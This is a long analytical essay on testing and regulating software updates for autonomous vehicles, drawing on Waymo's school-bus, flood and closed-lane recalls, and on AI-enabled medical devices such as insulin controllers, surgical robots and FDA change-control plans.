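An A/B test on the road also involves people who never agreed to take part. Even if the passenger has accepted the company's terms, a cyclist beside the car has not, and she can't tell which version is driving. The company could argue that every release is a kind of experiment and that holding back a safer version also puts her at risk, but this defence is fair only when earlier tests give good reason to expect an improvement.

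An A/B test on the road would also take too long. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, detecting a 20 percent improvement over the human rate of reported injuries takes 161 million miles, or about a year of driving by the imaginary fleet. Comparing two versions would take even longer because both injury rates are uncertain. The developers would have replaced both versions long before the test finished.

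Differences between vehicles make updates harder to test. A carmaker might sell six models with three brake systems and four camera arrangements. If some owners postpone updates, five older software versions may also be in use, which makes 360 combinations. A single test bench that needed a day for each would take almost a year to test one update. Engineers can concentrate on the combinations most likely to behave differently, but they have to know which ones those are. Robotaxi companies have an easier task because they own their cars and decide when to update them.

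### Testing a version before it drives

Developers can run the new software alongside the old, a practice called shadow mode. Both versions receive the same camera images, but only the old one controls the car, and the developers record where the new one would have acted differently. Because this exposes nobody to the new version's decisions, every car can take part. A fault that appears once in 100,000 miles could then show up on the first day.

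However, shadow mode is an open-loop test, because the old software keeps control of the car. It is therefore good at revealing single wrong decisions, such as setting off when the car should stay still, but poor at revealing errors that build up. It can also produce too many disagreements for people to review. If the two versions differ once a mile, the fleet produces 450,000 cases a day, so developers need automatic rules to pick out the dangerous ones. Those rules will miss dangers that nobody thought of.

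Change-impact analysis helps engineers decide what to test again. They trace which components use the changed part's output, which hazards those components help control, and which evidence in the safety case came from the old version. In ordinary code, they can follow the connections from one function to the next. After retraining a neural network, though, they have to treat all earlier evidence about it as out of date.

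In the conservative calculation by Zhao and colleagues, the number of miles a replacement version needs depends heavily on how confident engineers are that it is no worse than the old one. A careful impact analysis could provide some of that confidence, mainly for small changes to conventional code.

Developers can also add a safety assessment to the release pipeline. After each change, the server runs driving simulations, including reconstructions of past incidents, and checks each safety requirement separately. It blocks the release if the software fails any requirement, even if average performance has improved. The server can also list the claims in the safety case that no longer have up-to-date evidence, so engineers know what they still have to check by hand.

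These gates are best at stopping known faults from coming back. Suppose a new version passes 3,000 simulated encounters with a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, it could still fail in one encounter out of 1,000. If each of 3,000 robotaxis meets one stopped school bus a day, that rate would mean three illegal passes a day. Developers will learn even less from the result if they keep adjusting the software until it passes the same 3,000 simulations, so they need some scenarios they have not used before.

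### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, makes some of this compulsory in the countries that apply it, including Japan and European Union members. A manufacturer must show that it has a working software update management system and obtain a certificate, which lasts for up to three years.

For each update, the manufacturer must identify the target cars and confirm that the update is compatible with their hardware and installed software. It must also find out which other systems depend on the updated one and assess whether the update affects safety or anything covered by the car's official approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. The regulation also introduces an identification number for software that matters to an approval, such as the steering approval. Inspectors can use this number to check whether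 a car is running an approved version.

The rules also require the car to have enough power to complete the installation. If an over-the-air installation fails or is interrupted, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must prevent anyone from driving the car until the installation finishes.

These rules address wrong versions and broken installations well. But the requirement to restore the previous version doesn't apply to an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. The regulation also doesn't prescribe shadow mode, a staged release or a maximum number of incidents, so much depends on how well the manufacturer assesses its own changes.

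The United States does not apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly intervenes after a defect appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall, which is a formal report of the defect and its remedy. The remedy can be an over-the-air update, so a recalled car may stay on the road. Waymo has filed several recalls of this kind, reporting how quickly the updates reached its fleet and what happened afterwards.

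### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that failed to stop. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. As a result of the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. To prevent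 the fault, a change-impact analysis would have had to connect the new prediction method with this older feature and with the hazard of passing a stopped bus.

Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last car received it eight weeks after the first known event. The recall, which the company decided on in December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

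Officials had asked for more than a software correction. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied, or planned to comply, with a request to keep its cars off the road while pupils were being picked up or dropped off. The request was in a letter that listed 19 documented incidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not meet a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

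The incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining several in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026 and another two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate. It explained that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported.

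Most incidents came after the fix, but the period after it was much longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, while the following year had perhaps 38 school weeks. If the fix had done nothing and the cars had met the same number of buses each week, about 83 percent of the incidents would have come afterwards. If the true share was 60 percent, the weekly rate fell by about two thirds.

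Both possibilities are consistent with "a majority". Distinguishing them would require monthly counts of incidents and of the stopped buses the cars encountered. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the query, notes that the total is not public. It also reports Waymo's statement that the company has had no citations since March. That suggests a later improvement, although police don't see every illegal pass. But even on the favourable reading, the cars kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo had called its fixes sufficient. The later incidents may have a different cause from the one Waymo corrected, which is one of the things NHTSA wants to find out.

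### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with software going back to March 2022, so restoring the previous month's version would not have removed the fault.

Waymo instead reduced the operational design domain on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. This is probably the closest thing a car fleet has to a rollback, because it takes effect quickly and doesn't require fixing the driving software first. But it was an interim measure, and it works only as well as the weather data and the maps. In May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*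 (2026) to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

Closed motorway lanes were a more persistent problem. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. In some cases the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and in some it had failed to recognise the construction zone.

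Waymo restricted motorway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started to return to motorways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites the recall report as saying that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling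 roadblock, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using motorways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed lanes, and it was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

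Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already completed the update for this recall on 6 November. Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's entire driverless fleet.

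| Recall | Vehicles | Events reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Update on 5–17 November 2025, under review since November 2026 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Restrictions the same day, final remedy to follow |
| Motorway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Motorway restrictions, then an update on 16–29 June |
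| Closed motorway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11, no collisions or injuries | Withdrawal from motorways, remedy in development |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Update completed on 6 November |

### Fast fixes and shared faults

The speed of these responses is an advantage. Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days for the school buses and in 13 for the construction zones, and it restricted driving near floods within a day. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a workshop, and some never do. When a human driver learns from a mistake, other drivers usually don't benefit, whereas a good correction to Waymo's software improves thousands of cars.

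A fault spreads just as widely. Of the 24 motorway events in the two recalls, at least 15 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same kind of closure, perhaps at the same place. This weakens calculations that treat every mile as independent, because a fleet can cover a million motorway miles without trouble and still have met only a few different layouts of cones.

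As soon as one car enters a closed lane, the company can mark that stretch as unavailable and route its other cars around it, even without understanding the fault. This could prevent a fourth or fifth entry at the same site, provided that a person or program notices the first within minutes.

The closed-lane incidents recurred after the April measures, after the June update and again after the update of 6 November. Each fix may well have corrected a different cause: in April the cars ignored signs at ramps, while in May some of them gave other hazards too much priority. If so, Waymo was correcting causes one at a time while construction workers still faced the same danger of a car driving through their site at speed.

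A stricter practice would be to keep the restriction in place until tests cover the whole hazard. Repeating the 13 known events in a simulator would show only that the software now handles those 13. To show at 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, testers would need to try it on about 3,000 different closures without it entering any. Simulations and drives with a person at the wheel could supply many of these.

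The same reasoning favours the request from Texas. Waymo would have lost some journeys on school days by suspending service at pick-up and drop-off times, but it could have lifted the restriction once the data showed that the fix worked. The best argument against the suspension is that people would have made some of those journeys with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so when it decided on the recall. This is a strong argument against withdrawing robotaxis altogether, but a much weaker one against a restriction of a few hours a day, aimed at a fault that the company knew about and had only just tried to correct.

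### What a dashboard of averages leaves out

Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The recall covered illegal passes of stopped school buses, which did not affect those figures because none led to a collision. A fleet therefore needs other kinds of monitoring that can reveal a danger before it raises the crash rate.

One is the investigation of single events. Waymo's flood recall was based on one event, with nobody in the car, that would not be visible in any average. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. This is one more minor-injury crash in the fleet's statistics, but an investigator can ask whether the car should have been going more slowly, since it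 was drop-off time and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. If so, the software may be driving too fast past every school in every city, even on days when no child runs out.

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind the safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, calls such measures safety performance indicators. Each one compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. For a robotaxi, the indicators could include these:

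| Claim in the safety case | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The car stays still until a school bus retracts its stop arm | Early departures per 10,000 stopped buses |
| The map shows planned motorway closures before cars reach them | Share of closures that a car found before the map showed them |
| The car recognises cones in time to stop | Distance at which it first detected them |
| A remote operator can help a stranded car quickly | Time from the car's request to the operator's answer |

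Suppose the company claims at most one early departure per 10,000 stopped buses, and the fleet records three in its first 5,000 encounters with a new version. The claim allows for half an event on average in that many encounters. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more would be about 1.4 percent:

$$1-e^{-0.5}\left(1+0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.014$$

The company then has good reason to stop the release, although its crash rate hasn't changed. If a dashboard showed the same three events as three traffic violations in several hundred thousand miles, they would probably attract no attention. The company has to set the threshold before the release, because people who want to ship a new version can easily explain away three events afterwards.

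Such indicators still cover only the claims that somebody wrote down, so near misses are useful as a broader warning. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, but American reporting rules for automated vehicles concentrate on crashes. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. When a car drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone, there is no crash to report, and NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with media reports.

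Aviation has relied for decades on pilots to report near misses voluntarily. A robotaxi company can search its fleet's recordings instead, so nobody has to admit to a mistake, but the company then decides what counts as a near miss. If it starts counting only events within one second of a collision instead of two, the number will fall without any change in the driving. A regulator could prevent this by setting one definition for all companies and requiring them to apply it unchanged across software versions. The regulator should also ask how many situations of each kind the cars encountered. With monthly counts of both the stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered and the ones they passed illegally, NHTSA could calculate how much Waymo's fix had reduced the rate of illegal passes.

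## What carries over to medical devices that act on the body?

Companies that make medical devices usually need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a product that could injure someone, and often again before they change it. American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles. How much a device maker has to prove depends largely on what the product does with its output.

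### Findings, advice and treatment

Some medical software only reports a finding. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a hypothetical program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. Developers can test such a program on stored images, because its answers don't change the images. Few developers test further. Epocrates reports that in a census of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Only three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that patients experience directly, such as death or readmission to hospital.

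Other software recommends a dose or a setting. In another of the FDA's examples, a program recommends ventilator settings and a clinician enters them. A test on stored records can show how often the recommendations are wrong, but harm also depends on how often clinicians accept the wrong ones. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the FDA wants health professionals to be able to independently review the basis for recommendations from some decision-support software that it doesn't regulate as a device. Developers can test whether this review works by adding wrong recommendations to a simulated shift and counting how many the clinicians catch.

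When a device delivers treatment itself, nobody can catch a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, from the consultancy Innolitics' database of FDA records, quotes a legal definition that covers software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. Each dose changes later readings, so stored records can't show how well the software controls glucose. The evidence for the iLet, one such controller, was a randomised trial with 440 adults and children, according to Innolitics. When the FDA authorised another controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, in 2019, it also ordered a study of safety in everyday use after the product went on sale.

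The legal risk class hardly reflects these differences. Insulin controllers are in class II, the middle of three. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024, most of them for radiology, were also in class II. The extra duty comes from the evidence the FDA requires for each type of device within the class.

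### How a sensor reading becomes a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures or death.

Automated insulin delivery connects a sensor, a controller and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, typically every five minutes. Its readings lag behind blood glucose by several minutes. The controller combines the readings with past doses and with meals that the user has announced. According to Innolitics, one controller, Tidepool Loop, uses this information to predict glucose up to six hours ahead. The pump then delivers insulin under the skin through a thin tube. Many controllers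 use equations with parameters that adapt to the user, rather than a neural network, but acting on a measurement raises the same problems.

A simplified formula for a correction dose is

$$D=\frac{\hat G-G^*}{S}-I$$

where $\hat G$ is the sensor reading, $G^*$ is the target, $S$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and $I$ is insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. Take a target of 110 mg/dL, an $S$ of 50 mg/dL and no earlier insulin. A reading of 170 leads to a dose of 1.2 units, which should bring glucose down by 60, to the target. But if the sensor reads 60 too high and the true value is already 110, the same dose brings it down to 50, a serious low. If $e$ is the sensor's error, glucose ends up at

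$$G-S(D+I)=G-(\hat G-G^*)=G^*-e$$

as long as the person doesn't eat and the controller makes no further adjustment. The whole measurement error has turned into an error in the body, in the opposite direction.

Once the insulin is under the skin, the controller can compensate only by withholding later insulin. If the person normally receives one unit an hour, withholding 1.2 units takes 72 minutes, and the controller starts only when the sensor reads correctly again. Designers therefore limit automatic doses, and some controllers give only part of a calculated correction at once. A lower target leaves less room for error. HCPLive's *MiniMed Vivera Algorithm* (2026) describes a new algorithm that allows a target of 90 mg/dL. With that target, the same sensor error would lower glucose to 30 mg/dL in the simplified formula.

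### Why time in range can hide a dangerous low

Researchers commonly judge these systems by time in range, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Doctors usually aim for more than 70 percent. A system could raise a user's time in range from 65 to 75 percent over two weeks but also cause one three-hour low below 54 mg/dL during the night. The user would gain about 34 hours in range, and the low would take up only 0.9 percent of the two weeks, within the usual separate limit of 1 percent of time below 54. Fourteen lows of 13 minutes each would produce the same percentage but be much less dangerous than three hours of low glucose in someone who is asleep.

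The FDA record for the iLet lists lows separately. According to Innolitics, time in range rose by 12 percentage points, or almost three hours a day, and time below 54 mg/dL fell by 0.15 points, or about two minutes a day. So the improvement didn't come with more lows on average. But a few participants could have had more or longer lows, because the average includes everyone who improved. To find them, researchers have to report the distribution across people and each person's longest low, along with any seizures or emergencies.

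Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that current systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise. Bellini (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the first human trial of Vivera, in which 24 adults used it for three phases of three weeks. They kept time in range above 70 percent even without announcing meals. Not having to announce meals would help people who forget, but 24 people are too few to establish safety. Even if nobody had a severe low in a three-week phase, the rate among similar users could still be as high as 12 percent per phase, at 95 percent confidence.

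Exercise can cause low blood sugar in people who take insulin, because their muscles take up more glucose while earlier doses are still working. HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) explains that fear of low blood sugar keeps many people from exercising, so a new consensus definition of fully automated insulin delivery systems includes a test with 30 minutes of moderate exercise. Only systems in the top tier have to pass it. A system can do well over an average week because its users hardly move, so an exercise test seems useful for the lower tiers too, at least to tell users what to expect.

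### Simulated patients instead of animals

In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Its equations describe how glucose enters the blood from food and the liver, how tissues use it, and how insulin travels from under the skin and takes effect. The developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by varying the parameters to reproduce differences between real people. The controller under test can dose each virtual patient through a simulated pump and respond to the glucose readings from a simulated sensor.

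In the simulator, researchers can announce a meal at twice its real size, or make the sensor read 60 mg/dL too high all night, without hurting anyone. An animal trial covers only a few subjects, and their glucose metabolism differs from that of people. A glucose model is also easier to validate than a model of city traffic, because researchers can measure most of the relevant quantities in people.

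The simulator reproduces only what its equations describe. The version accepted in 2008 didn't model exercise, illness or stress. Later versions added features such as changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. If none of the 300 virtual patients has severely low blood sugar, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the share of patients who would, but only for people whom the simulator represents correctly. Pump failures such as tears, leaks and dead batteries occur in the simulation only if somebody programs them in. The simulator replaced animal trials, but human trials are still needed to test how the whole system works with real bodies, habits and mistakes.

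### Recent recalls

The three recalls in this table have nothing to do with the formula for calculating a dose.

| Recalled product | Fault | Harm reported to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors | Readings below the true glucose level | 860 serious injuries and 7 deaths by 7 January 2026 |
| Omnipod 5 pumps | Torn tube leaks insulin inside the pump | 476 serious injuries, no deaths by 17 April 2026 |
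| Tandem phone app, version 2.7 | Repeated crashes drain the pump's battery | 224 injuries, no deaths by 15 April 2024 |

Abbott's recall covered about 3 million glucose sensors, and none of the deaths reported by December 2025 happened in the United States, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* (2025). The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that falsely low readings could lead people to skip insulin or eat too many carbohydrates. A controller that received the same readings would withhold insulin without human confirmation.

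The Omnipod fault shows how little a controller can infer from glucose alone. When insulin leaks inside the pump, glucose stays high, so the controller commands more insulin, some of which also leaks. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026), which covers 1.24 million pumps, explains that the system may eventually reach its limit for automatic doses and alert the user. But the system responds to persistent high glucose and can't detect the leak directly. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) therefore told users not to rely only on alarms. A program could check for glucose that fails to fall as predicted, but an unannounced meal has the same effect. If announcing meals becomes optional, leaks will be harder to distinguish from meals.

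Tandem's phone app mainly displayed information from the pump and had limited control over it. Version 2.7 could crash and restart repeatedly, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump stopped. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024) covers 85,863 devices. Tandem released a correction in March, but in August it warned users that batteries might still run down and issued another version. An analysis of the dosing software alone would have missed this hazard, because the problem arose from the battery that the pump and its radio share.

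Software can also mishandle missing data. In one version of Tandem's pump software, if the sensor lost its connection and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at either end of the gap, the program filled in the trend incorrectly and could give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers only 85 pumps. According to RegDataLab, a later recall covered 122,958 pumps that could give an unexpected automatic dose when paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor.

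Even a correct command can produce a wrong dose. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1743-2026* reproduces a notice that MiniMed pumps deliver too much insulin when the user raises them above the point where the tube enters the body, and too little when the user lowers them, because gravity changes the pressure.

### Surgical robots and their accident reports

Most surgical robots in hospitals make no medical decisions. A surgeon moves the controls at a console, and the robot's arms repeat the movements inside the patient. These robots' accident record is still useful for judging autonomous surgery, because a robot that operates by itself would have the same kinds of arms, cables and electrical instruments.

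*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of equipment fell into patients in 1,557 cases, with 119 injuries and one death. Sparks and damaged instrument covers accounted for 1,111 reports and nearly 193 injuries. In 1,078 cases, instruments operated in unintended ways, such as moving uncontrollably or switching themselves on, and 52 people were injured and two died.

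System errors and video problems caused comparatively few injuries, but they often forced surgeons to stop using the robot. In 462 of these 787 cases, surgeons finished the operation by another method. This fallback is valuable, but it requires a surgeon who can still operate without the robot.

The counts are hard to turn into rates. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98 percent of the reports, and the other 2 percent were voluntary. A manufacturer can report only what it hears about, and a busy surgical team may not mention a fault that hurt nobody. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat the figures as lower bounds. They also found 160 reports that described an injury but were filed as malfunctions or "other".

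Under-reporting makes trends ambiguous too. Reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while reported injuries and deaths had stayed near 83 per 100,000 since 2007. Robots may have malfunctioned more often while surgeons coped well, or hospitals and manufacturers may have started to report more minor faults. Reported deaths were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The first group of operations is more dangerous even without a robot, so the difference does not measure the robot's contribution.

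### Robots that operate by themselves

In July 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported an experiment with a robot called SRT-H, which had learned from recordings of people performing part of a gallbladder operation. One neural network chose the next step and described it in words, and another turned the description into movements. The robot clipped and cut a duct and an artery in 17 steps. It completed all eight attempts without human help, correcting itself an average of about six times per attempt. The corrections are encouraging because small mistakes tend to compound in imitation learning.

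The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so the tests involved no bleeding, no breathing and no risk to a patient. The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but at 95 percent confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent. Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder operations. To show that a robot does no worse, a trial would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, described in work published in 2022, sewed intestines together in four living pigs. This tested it on moving tissue, but four animals are also too few to show how often rare injuries would occur.

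### Moving a model to another hospital

A surgical robot or a ventilator controller also has to work in hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The best evidence on how well software does this comes from programs that report findings rather than act on the body. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. On new X-rays from the same hospitals, it scored the patient with pneumonia higher than the patient without it in 93 percent of randomly chosen pairs. At a third hospital, the figure fell to 82 percent.

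The network could identify which hospital a picture came from almost without error. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of one hospital's pictures and only 1 percent of the other's, so identifying the hospital was a good way to predict pneumonia. This shortcut did not help at other hospitals, and a test on held-out pictures from the same two hospitals could not have exposed it.

A commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse. Its developer reported a score of 76 to 83 percent on the same kind of comparison. Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found a score of 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. Per 1,000 hospital stays, the model raised about 180 alerts, 22 of them for patients who had sepsis, and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors can ignore a bad alert, though doing so takes time. A machine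 that started treatment on every alert would have treated about 158 patients per 1,000 stays for a condition they didn't have.

The model's stated probabilities can also become wrong. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of skin-cancer detection, found that its model's calibration drifted on a different group of patients and that a simple local correction was unreliable. A device that acts on the body may use a probability threshold to decide when to give treatment or hand over to a clinician. If cases rated 95 percent certain are right only 80 percent of the time at a new hospital, the error rate in those cases is 20 percent instead of the expected 5 percent.

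A hospital should therefore run such a device in shadow mode first and then let it act within narrow limits. Shadow mode can reveal incompatible sensors and unfamiliar patients, but not the effects of the device's own decisions. Starting an insulin controller on a new user is a similar transfer. Vivera can start automated dosing from the user's total daily insulin, with no trial period in manual mode. This is convenient, but the controller has little information about the user in the first days, so its dose limits should be strictest then.

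### Risk management and software standards

ISO 14971 is the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm is, reduce the risk where necessary, judge what remains and keep collecting information after sale. They often calculate the probability of harm in two steps:

$$P(\text{harm})=P_1\times P_2$$

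$P_1$ is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and $P_2$ is the probability that it then injures someone. If a sensor reads far too high once in 10,000 hours, and one such episode in 50 leads to a severe low, each user can expect one severe low every 500,000 hours, or 57 years, but 100,000 users would have almost five a day.

The standard ranks safe design above alarms, and alarms above warnings in the manual. A limit on automatic insulin doses is therefore better than an instruction to watch for symptoms. This order also suits learned components, because a dose limit works even if nobody knows when the model will make a mistake. Estimating $P_1$ is harder, since a model's error rate in a trial may not apply to other patients.

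The American standards body AAMI published guidance in 2022 on applying ISO 14971 to AI and machine learning. It keeps the same process and lists additional causes of harm that engineers might overlook, such as biased or incomplete training data, people trusting the output too much, and models that change as they learn. This helps engineers ask better questions, but it can't replace missing data on how likely each harm is.

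IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers plan, write, test and maintain medical software. It has three safety classes: A if a failure can't injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause serious injury or death. Software that commands insulin doses would normally be in class C unless something outside the software reduces the risk. The requirements for tracing each function to a specification are hard to apply to neural networks, as they are under ISO 26262 for cars. But the rules for controlling versions and investigating problems carry over well if developers also apply them to training data and trained models. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that standards are not automatically law everywhere, and this is true of both IEC 62304 and ISO 26262.

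### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that wants to retrain a medical model may need new permission from the FDA each time. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future changes together with the original device. The plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and whether it will apply to every device or only to certain hospitals or patients.
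- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedure for each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, supporting another make of sensor, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. They must keep the device within its intended use. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition, a change listed in its plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it has to apply again.

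The choice of comparison also matters when a company retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The retrained monitor may be slightly less sensitive, within a stated margin of the original device. If the original detects 90 percent of emergencies and the margin is 2 points, no later version should fall below 88 percent. If the company compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each pass the test and together lower the figure to 80 percent.

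The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates. It also allows versions for individual hospitals, but this leaves less evidence about each version. If 3,000 patients use one version without a serious injury, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the serious injury rate. If 50 hospitals each use their own version on 60 of those patients, the bound for each version is 5 percent. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update. For an insulin pump, a rollback restores the old dosing rules but can't remove insulin already delivered under the new ones.

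The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding. The agency also planned to finish guidance for all medical devices in fiscal year 2026 (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*). In Europe, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance. A proposed reform would add similar plans to the EU law on medical devices.

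Few manufacturers use the plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Almarie and colleagues found 28 among the 168 devices of 2024 alone, and Innolitics counted 30 among 295 in 2025. These last two counts total 58, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. One likely reason is that the FDA's records are inconsistent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and its individual summaries did not match for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans.

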